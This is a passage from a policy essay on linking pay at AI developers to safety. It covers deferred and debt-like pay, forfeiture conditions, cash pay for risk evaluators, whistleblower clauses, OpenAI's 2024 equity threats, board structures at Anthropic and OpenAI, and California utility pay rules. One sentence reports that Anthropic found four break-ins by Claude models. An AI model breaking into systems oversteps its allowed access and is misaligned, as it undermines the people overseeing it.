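A board that adopts deferral because it wants caution isn't trying to evade its own rule, so deferral is less likely to backfire than when a regulator imposes it. Senior people at AI developers also tend to have excellent offers elsewhere, and a moderate delay works best for people in that position. But waiting still has a cost, so a board that wants a ten-year delay should check whether the same money would buy more caution as a larger award with a four-year delay.

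### Pay that behaves like a loan

A share gains value when a company's gamble succeeds. Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes an executive at a later date, such as a pension with no separate fund behind it. The executive gets no more than that sum if the company does well and may get nothing if it fails, so she has reason to think like a lender.

In the earlier example, an early release would raise the share price by 5% if it went well but might destroy the company. An executive who owned only shares and considered only money would accept up to about a 4.8% chance of ruin. If she also had debt-like pay equal in value to her shares, she would gain the same from success but lose twice as much from failure. Her limit would roughly halve, to about 2.4%, which would still be a reckless gamble with other people's safety.

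There is some evidence that this works in banks. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis, though this may be because cautious banks prefer to pay this way. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two proposals that go further. Edmans and Liu would combine shares with debt-like pay, and Bolton and colleagues would tie a bank chief's pay to the price of insurance against the bank defaulting, which rises before a failure.

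Ordinary debt-like pay would give executives little extra reason to prevent a disaster that the company would survive. BP did not go bankrupt after Deepwater Horizon, so its executives would still have received any fixed sums it owed them. The Swiss bank UBS avoided this weakness by setting triggers well above the point of failure. From 2013, it paid part of its senior staff's deferred bonuses in a form of bond that top executives would lose if the bank's main capital ratio fell below 10%, and others would lose if it fell below 7%.

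An AI developer could owe its executives a fixed amount of cash that they would forfeit after a defined safety failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers it good practice to defer more of a bonus in shares and less in cash, because shares respond to the firm's performance. That suits a bank whose main danger is losing its own money. At a fast-growing AI developer, deferred shares would also reward executives for faster growth, while deferred cash would reward them only for avoiding the failure.

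### Holding shares after leaving

Bhagat and Bolton recommend paying bank executives' incentive compensation entirely in shares and options that they can't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving. Outside banking, ExxonMobil has long held back half of its senior executives' stock awards for at least ten years.

A rule like this would have prevented most of the selling at Bear Stearns and Lehman. The hypothetical head of product, who sold 4,000 shares for $600,000 soon after they vested, would still own those shares when any problems with her first model came to light.

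However, a holding period only stops her selling. Unless the award also contains a malus condition, the board can't cancel the shares, and she loses money only if investors think the failure will hurt the company. If the harm falls mainly on other people, the share price may hardly move.

A lock-up that ends only after retirement also gives people a reason to leave. An executive who can't sell $20 million in shares until two years after her departure can get the money sooner by resigning, and an AI developer may not want to encourage the people who understand its models best to do that. A lock-up that runs for a fixed period from vesting avoids this. The company should let her sell enough shares to cover the tax due at vesting, or she could owe more than she has in cash.

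### What should cost an executive her deferred pay

The simplest condition for withholding or reclaiming pay is that serious harm occurred, whoever was to blame. This gives executives a reason to look for dangers nobody has listed, and it doesn't depend on an investigation they might influence. But executives can lose pay through bad luck, and people can become reluctant to admit that their model caused the harm. A condition based on fault is fairer but much easier to dispute.

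A board could combine the two. It could cancel a modest part of everyone's deferred pay after severe harm that outsiders would learn about anyway, and keep the large penalties for conduct. The percentages here are illustrative:

| What happened | Deferred pay lost |
|---|---|
| Someone hid test results or an incident from the board or auditors | 100% |
| Someone released a model without the required tests or approval | 50% to 100% |
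| Severe harm followed a warning that an executive ignored | 50% to 100% |
| Severe harm occurred although everyone took reasonable care | 10% |
| Staff found a fault, reported it quickly and fixed it | None |

The first two conditions apply even if no harm follows. UK bank regulators likewise want firms to consider cutting pay after a failure that caused no loss. This matters most for rare disasters, because skipping a safety test usually doesn't lead to one.

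The gap between the top and bottom rows creates most of the incentive to report. If concealing an incident costs an executive ten times as much pay as the worst honest accident, she has a strong financial reason to report a problem when she learns of it. That holds only if she thinks she might get caught, so the board also needs people who look for hidden incidents.

The list of reasons for cancelling pay should be specific, and staff should see it before they accept an award. Vague reasons can make people afraid to criticise the company, as OpenAI's threat to departing employees' vested equity showed in 2024.

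### How long after release to wait

No AI developer has published figures like the UK regulator's on how long bad decisions take to surface. Some failures surface quickly, as when Anthropic found the last of its four known break-ins by Claude models about seven months after it happened. Others could take much longer. Once a developer releases a model for public download, people can keep using it for years after the developer has moved on to newer models. A flaw in how one model was trained can also pass to its successors, and staff may not notice it until then.

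Holding pay back for four years is a reasonable starting point, mainly because banks have tried it. A developer could then improve on that period by recording, for every serious fault, when someone made the decision that led to it, when the model was released and when someone discovered the fault. If most faults surface within 18 months of release, four years is longer than necessary. These records would still leave out faults that nobody has found.

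A board can't learn much about an executive's care from four years without a disaster, since careless executives usually get through them too. A bank can't rerun 2006 to check how careful its executives were, but an AI developer that keeps a copy of an old model can test it again with better methods. Before releasing the last part of an executive's deferred pay, the board could have outsiders retest the models she approved. If they found a dangerous behaviour that the original tests should have caught, the board would have evidence of carelessness without waiting for someone to get hurt. The outsiders would have to judge her by the methods available at the time, which is difficult once they know what the new tests found.

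### Who should lose the money

When something goes wrong, the Prudential Regulation Authority now requires banks to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain, as well as that of the person closest to the failure. Two respondents to its consultation asked how to decide this when a manager's connection to a failure was unclear. The regulator declined to set a threshold. It judges managers by whether they took reasonable steps to prevent the problem.

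That question is easier for UK banks to answer because each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. An AI developer could keep a similar record for each major release, noting before launch who approved the model, who could have delayed it, who set the testing budget and timetable, and who objected. At Texas City, such a record would have included the executives who demanded budget cuts as well as the refinery manager who had to make them. It would also protect anyone who argued for more testing and was overruled.

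The person who signs a release may then refuse to approve anything risky, which is partly the purpose. But she may also try to have someone junior sign instead. The board can prevent this by naming the responsible executives itself and holding them accountable even when they delegate.

A company can still cancel an executive's pay after she leaves if her awards continue to vest and remain open to cancellation. If she gives them up by leaving, however, a competitor hiring her may offer to replace them, and the safety condition is lost with the old awards. UK bank rules address this by requiring that the new employer be able to cut the replacement award if the old employer finds that she did something wrong. AI developers have no such arrangement, but a developer could still attach its own safety conditions to any replacement award and ask whether the previous employer had frozen the original.

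## Paying safety staff and other employees

Executives rely on staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous. At most AI developers, the people who run the tests and write the risk assessments own shares like other employees, so a finding that delays a launch can cost them money.

### Cash for the people who judge risk

Suppose a risk evaluator, who tests models for dangers or advises on whether to release them, has $3 million of unvested stock units. She finds a serious problem and expects that reporting it will delay a launch and take 5% off the share price. An honest report would cost her $150,000. She may well make it anyway, but she has a financial reason to call the result inconclusive. One proposed remedy is to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity.

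Cost isn't much of an obstacle for a large developer. Replacing $600,000 a year of equity with cash for each of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, and the company would issue fewer shares. Doing the same for 1,000 engineers would cost $600 million, but the proposal covers only people who judge risk. OpenAI spent more than ten times that on its August 2026 share buyback. A small startup might not have the cash.

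Recruitment is harder while share prices are rising. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between February 2026 and its first day of trading in November. New investment explains part of the increase, but an evaluator on cash pay would still have missed out on her colleagues' very large gains. The company could put some of her pay into a fund that tracks the whole stock market, so her savings would grow without depending on any one launch. That wouldn't match what her colleagues made in 2026, and some good candidates would turn the job down.

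Some people object that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person who gives it loses money by doing so, and they may resent an evaluator who can lower the share price without losing any. This objection has some force at a company whose executives can ignore an evaluation. But the prospect of losing money will keep other evaluators quiet. If the company has committed in advance to what it will do at each test result, nobody needs the evaluator's sacrifice as evidence that a warning is serious.

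The choice depends partly on whether evaluators aren't raising concerns or executives are ignoring them. Staff at Texas City warned in writing that someone would probably die, so paying them differently would not have helped.

An evaluator without shares also loses less if she raises a false alarm, though she would still lose her job if the company failed. The company should therefore use later evidence to check her judgements, including any false alarms.

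The company also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. A researcher may spend a third of her time on safety tests, and the chief executive judges risk whenever he approves a release. A workable rule might cover anyone who signs a risk assessment or can block a launch, except the top executives. Their awards can carry safety conditions instead. An engineer who joins the evaluation team with $10 million of shares would also have to sell them, because otherwise moving her to a cash salary would barely change her incentives. She should sell on dates fixed in advance, because she will often know about problems that investors don't.

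### Who decides an evaluator's pay

Cash pay won't make an evaluator independent if the head of product decides her raise. The Financial Stability Forum, the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board, addressed this problem for banks in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The principles state that risk-control staff's pay should be independent of the business areas they oversee and reflect their importance. Front-line staff should have no influence over it. The commentary adds that if the pay is too low, a bank may not attract good enough people and the risk-control staff's authority may suffer.

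The principle doesn't forbid risk staff from owning the bank's shares, but its commentary warns against pay that depends heavily on short-term measures. At an AI developer, the share price may respond to a single launch. Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would therefore go further than the banking rule, but it would address the same concern. The principle's point about authority also matters, because engineers are unlikely to defer to a safety team that earns half as much as they do.

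Any bonus for evaluators should depend on the quality of their work, measured, for example, by whether outside testers later find serious problems they missed. A bonus for each problem found would encourage them to exaggerate their findings.

Anthropic applies a similar idea to the trustees who elect most of its directors. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested" and contrasted them with company directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. But the trustees don't test models or approve releases. They depend on directors for information, and the directors depend on executives and evaluators, who may all own shares.

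### How vesting puts a price on dissent

If the hypothetical head of product resigned in protest just after her first batch vested, she would give up unvested units worth $3.9 million at $130 each. She would lose the same amount if the company fired her for objecting, so staying to argue could also cost her that money.

The amount she loses also depends on the date she leaves. If she had left a day earlier, she would have lost another 10,000 units, or $1.3 million. With quarterly vesting, that extra loss would be $325,000, and with monthly vesting, about $108,000. More frequent vesting still leaves her with a lot to lose, but it removes the large reward for keeping quiet until a particular day.

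Vested shares should be safe from this pressure, but until May 2024 OpenAI's exit paperwork put them at risk too. Willison quotes the first report, by Kelsey Piper of Vox, which described an agreement that banned departing employees from criticising the company for life and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

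Leaked documents then showed how OpenAI had applied the terms. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, and in at least two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped mentioning cancellation and warned him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. That could have left him with no practical way to sell his shares.

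Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms. He may have signed without reading them closely. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2025).

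OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first report. It told former staff it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. In August 2024, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman about a complaint OpenAI whistleblowers had made to the SEC. Grassley (2024) worried that the company's agreements might be stopping staff from going to regulators.

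The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because former employees only had to believe that it might. Nobody can know how many signed and kept quiet. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing and expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. Futurism reported his decision alongside OpenAI's denial.

Jacob Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reported that he had been there for four months and that staff must complete six before any equity vests. (Fortune's headline has him at the lab for three years, which may include his previous job at OpenAI.)

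Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could rise if his warning hurt only Anthropic, or fall if it hurt the whole industry. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

His sacrifice made the warning more newsworthy, which supports the argument that a costly warning is more credible. But a company that relies on such warnings will hear only from people who can afford to give them, and often only as they leave. In December 2025, OpenAI reportedly dropped its six-month wait before new employees' first shares vest, partly so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before then.

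### Punishing concealment without punishing criticism

A developer may still want to cancel the shares of someone who hides a dangerous fault. It needs a contract that allows this without letting managers use the same power against critics.

Banks already combine pay forfeiture and protections for speaking up in one document. Under Goldman Sachs' *Short-Term RSU Award* (2026), a template for stock unit agreements, an employee can lose all her undelivered units if the bank's committee finds that she "Failed to Consider Risk". The bank can suspend delivery while it investigates. Another clause preserves her right to give a government authority information she reasonably believes to be true, use the bank's reporting channels and speak to her own lawyer.

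That clause doesn't clearly protect an employee who criticises the bank in a newspaper. An AI developer should go further, because a model can be dangerous without breaking any law that a regulator could enforce. The developer should also leave out a Goldman term under which an employee forfeits her units if she brings a case and gets any part of the agreement declared invalid, because staff need to be able to test whether their protection is enforceable.

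A developer's lawyers could start from two clauses like these:

> The committee may cancel unvested awards if it finds that the holder knowingly hid, altered or destroyed information about a serious safety problem that their job required them to report.

> The company will not cancel, reduce or delay any award, or exclude anyone from a share sale, because they raised a safety concern in good faith, criticised the company or refused to promise not to criticise it. This applies whether they spoke to colleagues, a regulator or the public.

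The word "knowingly" protects an engineer who saw a warning sign and misjudged it, and "in good faith" protects a critic who turns out to be wrong. Mentioning share sales closes the gap that OpenAI relied on for its second threat.

The hardest case is when someone publishes confidential material while criticising the company. A developer has good reason to punish an employee who posts instructions for disabling a model's safeguards. But companies call almost everything confidential, including embarrassing test results. The exception allowing punishment should therefore cover only material that would itself help someone cause serious harm, and people outside management should decide whether it applies.

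A company could also get around the speech clause by firing a critic for "poor performance" and letting her unvested units lapse. To prevent this, the pay plan could let her units keep vesting if she is dismissed after making a safety complaint, unless the company shows that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who expects to lose her job might then invent a complaint, so someone independent would need to review these cases.

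State law already gives some staff similar protection. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts to stop covered employees from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. California also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who reported monthly updates.

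The Act covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and its listed recipients for their reports don't include journalists or the public. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contract could protect her more clearly.

### Engineers and product teams

Most people who build a model never write a risk assessment, but they make many small decisions that affect its safety. The Financial Stability Forum warned that large numbers of junior employees with bad incentives can harm a firm through individually insignificant actions.

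Rewards for reporting have the best evidence, though it comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Money is a likely reason. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and whistleblowers can receive a share of what it recovers from companies that defraud it. These rewards have to make up for serious career risks. Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

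Equity may discourage employees from reporting problems. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those that gave more were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 companies, and those that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than those exposed by whistleblowers.

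In a published discussion of the study, Richard Sloan called this evidence largely circumstantial. A booming company might grant more options and also have happier staff. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives a reasonable argument for the opposite effect, that employees with shares should want to report fraud because shareholders benefit when someone stops it early. But the paper also cites research that found stock pay reduced whistleblowing.

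Faults in AI models are usually honest mistakes, so a developer can probably get people to report them with much smaller rewards. It should pay according to how serious the fault is, as judged by someone outside the team, or it will receive many trivial reports. An engineer who can earn $5,000 by reporting a fault in her own work has a reason to put one there. The developer could pay only for faults in other people's work, and promise not to hold a fault against the engineer who made it if she reports it promptly.

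Team bonuses are a weaker tool. Suppose each of 20 engineers gets $10,000 if the team has no serious faults open at the end of the year. An engineer whose extra work raises the chance of success by five percentage points gains $500 on average. If she reports a new fault in late December, she could cost the team $200,000, so her colleagues may want her to wait until January. Shared bonuses for low injury rates create the same pressure to keep quiet. A team bonus is safer for a job that needs everyone and is hard to fake, such as getting a model to outside auditors by an agreed date.

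Promotion may matter more than either, because it can raise someone's pay for the rest of their career. If engineers see that the people who launch products get promoted, they won't take much notice of a $5,000 reward for finding faults. Maslen and Hopkins found that managers want recognition as well as money, which gives some support for using promotions, but their interviews were in other industries. Microsoft includes security in every employee's review, but outsiders can't tell whether security has decided anyone's promotion.

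If a company adds a safety section to its promotion form, it will mostly get well-written answers rather than better safety work. It would be more useful to ask a colleague from another team for an example of a risk the candidate found or a launch she delayed. The company could also compare how quickly safety staff and product staff are promoted.

### Losing staff to rivals

Any of these measures could fail if rivals hire away the people whose shares carry safety conditions. Banks had the same worry in 2009, when the Financial Stability Forum reported that market participants doubted pay reform would last unless it covered the whole industry. The Forum expected labour market pressure to force banks that acted alone back to common practice.

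AI developers have even more reason to worry. At Anthropic's listing, the average employee's options and stock units were worth more than 100 times a staff engineer's salary. A condition on that much equity could matter far more than a difference in salary to someone choosing an employer.

How much a forfeiture condition deters engineers depends on what triggers it. Suppose an engineer has $3 million of unvested units that she would lose for knowingly hiding a danger, and she sees a 1% chance that the committee would wrongly find against her. The condition costs her $30,000 on average, which her employer could offset with a slightly larger award. If she would instead lose all the units after any severe harm, whoever caused it, and she put the chance of that at 10%, the average cost would be $300,000. A cautious person would want more than these averages as compensation. A rival could attract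 many good engineers by offering to remove the broader condition, but the narrow one would mainly put off people who expect to hide dangers.

Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares makes them easier for rivals to hire, because a rival doesn't have to replace any unvested shares. Their employer could defer some of the cash, but deferred cash, like unvested shares, would make it expensive for them to resign in protest. A higher salary avoids this problem and is affordable because there are few evaluators.

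Evidence on why AI staff change jobs is patchy. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers within weeks, so money persuaded some people, or at least didn't put them off. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported that year that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have attracted them, but they may also have expected its shares to rise faster.

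A developer might want to use safety conditions to keep people from leaving. Goldman Sachs cancels stock units that a new employer has replaced, so that people who leave aren't paid twice. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs Seeks Return of Bonuses From Bankers for Jumping Ship* reported that the bank was also exploring whether to seize vested stock from two executives who had left, a step it usually reserved for misconduct. If an AI developer used a safety clause to seize vested stock from people who left, its staff would reasonably conclude that the clause was meant to enforce loyalty.

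Developers can't easily remove the competitive pressure by agreeing on common pay terms, because US antitrust law restricts deals between employers over pay and hiring. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that they had agreed not to recruit one another's staff.

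## Who sets the terms and who verifies the result

A safety bonus requires decisions about what the executive must do, whether she did it, how much she gets, and what the company tells shareholders. If one group makes all four decisions, it can change the standard after seeing the result without anyone else knowing.

### Dividing the work

A safety committee of directors should write the conditions before the year starts. Its members need to understand test results well enough to know which conditions are demanding. Someone independent of management, such as an outside auditor, should report after the year ends whether the executives met each condition. The compensation committee should then apply the pay terms it agreed in advance. The company should publish the conditions, the findings, the payout and the reasons for any departure from the formula.

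Suppose one condition is that outside auditors receive each new model at least 21 days before release, and the head of product hands one over 16 days before. An auditor checking only the dates will report a failure. The compensation committee might still pay the head of product, perhaps because the auditors had asked to start late, but it would have to say so publicly. A committee that did all four jobs could decide that an earlier draft of the model counted, record a pass and publish only the score. Transocean's system allowed something similar, because the managers responsible for each rig scored the severity of its incidents.

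When the work is split, a compensation committee may misapply a technical finding, and each group can blame another for a bad result. Putting one director on both committees would help with the first problem, but if the same few directors fill both, the check mostly disappears.

The two committees also need to agree on how a launch delay ordered by the safety committee affects commercial goals. If a 90-day delay made the head of product miss her launch goal, she would lose $175,000, while her safety goal is worth only $75,000. She would gain more by getting the safety committee overruled than by satisfying it. The company could choose not to count these delays against launch and revenue targets. The auditor should then record when the product was otherwise ready, or executives will want safety delays to hide late engineering.

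Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should be asked to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on compensation. That would reveal any conflict between pay and safety while the board still had time to fix it.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in a general vote, which the founders control with 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four seats, although one of them needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms.

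That arrangement suits a division of roles quite well. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists both men as directors chosen by the trust. The directors best placed to write safety conditions were therefore chosen by trustees who own no shares.

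The trust's majority was weaker in practice in early October, shortly before the listing, because one of its four seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He plainly shouldn't cast the deciding vote on his own pay. Letting him decide another co-founder's pay would be nearly as awkward, because Anthropic pays its co-founders equally.

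Anthropic is a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that it has used one of the resulting exemptions to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee. A company can use that exemption without using the separate one from having an independent compensation committee, so her seat is not evidence that executives help set executive pay. Her seat does matter for the trust, because the committee gets advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee. The notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives an executive an early chance to object to the people who will choose most of her board.

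Outside shareholders have little influence over these decisions. According to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the special founder share, so four of them can normally decide any general shareholder vote. If most of them can't agree, the founder share's votes are split the same way as those of the ordinary shares. The founder share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

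Equal pay among the founders makes individual penalties harder. Gerut quotes Anthropic as saying that it considers "internal parity" when it sets executive pay. If the board wanted to cancel part of Amodei's award after a rushed release, it would have to abandon parity or cut the pay of the other six founders, some of whom might have argued against the release. A shared penalty would give every founder a reason to stop a colleague from rushing, but also a reason to help hide a problem afterwards.

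A board that imposed large penalties might not keep its power for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would do this through a class of shares that votes only on certain matters, described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The people with the most to lose from safety conditions could then outvote the body protecting those conditions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that most of the directors who had removed Sam Altman left OpenAI's board after the company reinstated him in 2023.

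Shareholders who thought the trust was failing in its duties would struggle to enforce its terms. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group would need to hold 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote, so they presumably wouldn't count toward the 10%. The company, the founders' entity and the trustees have their own enforcement rights.

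Anthropic's rules on releasing models also limit what the board can use as a pay condition. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The assessment needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the risk. If Amodei's bonus as chief executive depended on "an adequate risk assessment", he would help decide whether he received it. His bonus should depend on an outside reviewer's finding instead.

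### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release it considers unsafe. Altman left the committee in 2024, which made it look more independent. In October 2025 the committee's role became part of agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were deciding whether to let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations.

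Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business. He can attend all of the business's board meetings and see its information on safety decisions. The other three committee members are directors of the business. Kolter could therefore tell those directors that an executive had ignored a safety condition, but he couldn't vote on the executive's pay. His role would be close to that of the auditor in a sound process, and it would work best if the directors had to publish a reply to what he told them.

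None of the commitments O'Brien describes concern pay. An attorney general might argue that a bonus for launching quickly affects safety and so falls under the promise to put safety first. OpenAI could answer that pay is an ordinary business decision. A board could avoid this dispute by sending every executive bonus plan to the safety committee for comment before approving it.

OpenAI's arrangement falls furthest short on publication. Kolter said the committee can request delays until the company has dealt with a risk, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If executives lost pay over a release the committee had stopped, outsiders might never learn why. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors take them seriously, or could end up existing only on paper.

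### Outside approval: California's electric utilities

California comes closest to having a regulator approve safety-linked pay. Its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its power lines had started several deadly fires. The Camp Fire alone killed 85 people. That July the state passed *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), which offers electric utilities a yearly safety certificate if they meet certain conditions. As set out in the current text published by FindLaw, these include:

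- a safety committee of the board whose members have relevant safety experience
- incentive pay for all executive officers based on "measurable and enforceable" goals, in a structure that makes safety a priority
- strict limits on guaranteed cash, and no guaranteed bonuses
- long-term pay, possibly in shares, that the utility holds back for at least three years

The law also allows, but does not require, a pay structure that ties all incentive pay to safety and cancels all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone.

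Utilities have a strong financial reason to want the certificate. When a certified utility asks to recover the costs of a fire from its customers, the state utilities commission presumes the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which issues the certificates. The law also set up a fund of about $21 billion for wildfire claims and limited how much certified utilities must repay the fund.

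Every quarter, a utility must report what its safety committee recommended and what the company did about the previous recommendations. The regulator must audit the issue if it doubts the report. An AI developer could adopt both rules without waiting for a law. Its reports would be public and would show whether executives were ignoring the safety committee.

The regulator reviews each plan against published guidelines, and consumer groups and the utilities can comment. It does send plans back. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* gives the dates of these reviews, including the following four:

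| Plan | First submitted | What happened next | Approved | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Gas & Electric, 2020 | January 17 | Public comments | June 30 | 165 |
| Bear Valley, 2021 | January 15 | Rejected April 14, revised May 24 | August 12 | 209 |
| PG&E, 2022 | March 14 | Last revised May 2 | July 28 | 136 |
| PG&E, 2023 | March 13 | Revised twice | September 20 | 191 |

None of these approvals came before the end of June, so executives worked for at least half the year without knowing their final terms. PG&E's 2023 approval came with just over three months left in the year. Before settling the last details, a company could also see which goals it was likely to miss. Late approval would be worse at an AI developer, which may release several models before the terms are final. The safety committee should finish the conditions before January, and a regulator should set its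 deadlines accordingly.

Energy Safety approves the structure of a pay plan but does not set anyone's salary, and each company's own directors still judge its performance for the year. That leaves directors much discretion, as the results at another utility, Southern California Edison, show. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that Edison's equipment had started 178 fires in 2024, up from 90 the year before, and that five contractors had died. The utility's parent company, Edison International, cut its executives' planned cash bonuses by 5%, and the utility cut its executives' by 3%. Even so, cash bonuses for four of the top five executives rose, by as much as 17%. Their stock awards were worth much more than the bonuses and did not depend on safety.

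A plan can pass a safety review and still pay executives more after a bad year for safety. The regulator could prevent this by approving the size of the penalty along with the list of goals. If executives know that twice as many fires will cost them 5%, they can judge how much the rule matters.

A fatal-fire penalty can also cancel only money that hasn't been paid out. Investigators took about six months to confirm that PG&E's lines had caused the Camp Fire, so the cause of an autumn fire could easily still be unconfirmed when the company pays its bonuses in spring. The three-year holding requirement helps with long-term awards, but it doesn't cover cash bonuses.

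It would be hard to tell whether the pay rule has prevented fires. Since 2019 utilities have also buried power lines, cut back trees, shut off power in high winds and adjusted equipment to cut the current faster when something touches a line. The number of fires also varies from year to year with the weather. Every large investor-owned utility in California came under the rule at about the same time, so researchers have no similar company in the state without the rule for comparison.

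In August 2019, the judge in PG&E's bankruptcy refused to let the company pay safety bonuses to a dozen top executives, because he saw no reason to pay them extra for what they should already have been doing. That objection is fair when a safety bonus comes on top of existing pay, but weaker when the board takes the money from the launch and revenue bonuses.

A state could offer AI developers the same bargain of legal protection in return for an approved pay plan, but that could easily make safety worse. Suppose the protection saved a developer $500 million a year in expected damages, while the plan put $10 million of executives' bonuses at risk. The company would lose much more incentive to be careful than its executives would gain. A state that wants such plans would do better to require them and leave liability unchanged.

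### What AI laws say about pay

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes nearest to a rule on incentives. It is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Measure 8.3 concerns "a healthy risk culture". One of the signs it lists is setting incentives, and giving risk staff enough independence, "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks. (Systemic risks are those large enough to affect the public or the economy widely.)

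This wording applies to staff who assess and reduce risks, so a developer could point to cash pay for its evaluators as evidence that it complies. The wording doesn't clearly cover a chief executive's shares, and the code sets no minimum amount, weight or deferral period. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

Measure 8.1 of the code calls for developers to give different people responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring them and providing assurance that the work was done properly. A company that has already assigned those jobs knows who should write its pay conditions and who should check them.

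Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, sets requirements for executive pay. But California does require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. A developer could write its pay rule into that framework, and the state attorney general could then act if the board paid a bonus that the rule prohibited. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

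### Credit for taking pay back

In March 2023 the US Justice Department's Criminal Division began a trial programme that rewarded companies for penalising employees through their pay. A company that settled a criminal case with the division could reduce its fine by the amount of pay it recovered or withheld from wrongdoers and from managers who knew about the wrongdoing or ignored it. If it tried in good faith to recover pay and failed, prosecutors could still reduce the fine by up to 25% of the amount it had sought. Every company that settled also had to build legal compliance into its bonus system.

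The second part makes clawbacks more attractive, because the company keeps the recovered pay and owes a smaller fine. But the sums have been small. When the chemicals company Albemarle settled a bribery case in 2023, it received a reduction in its penalty equal to the roughly $763,000 in bonuses it had withheld. That was about a third of one percent of the total settlement of more than $218 million.

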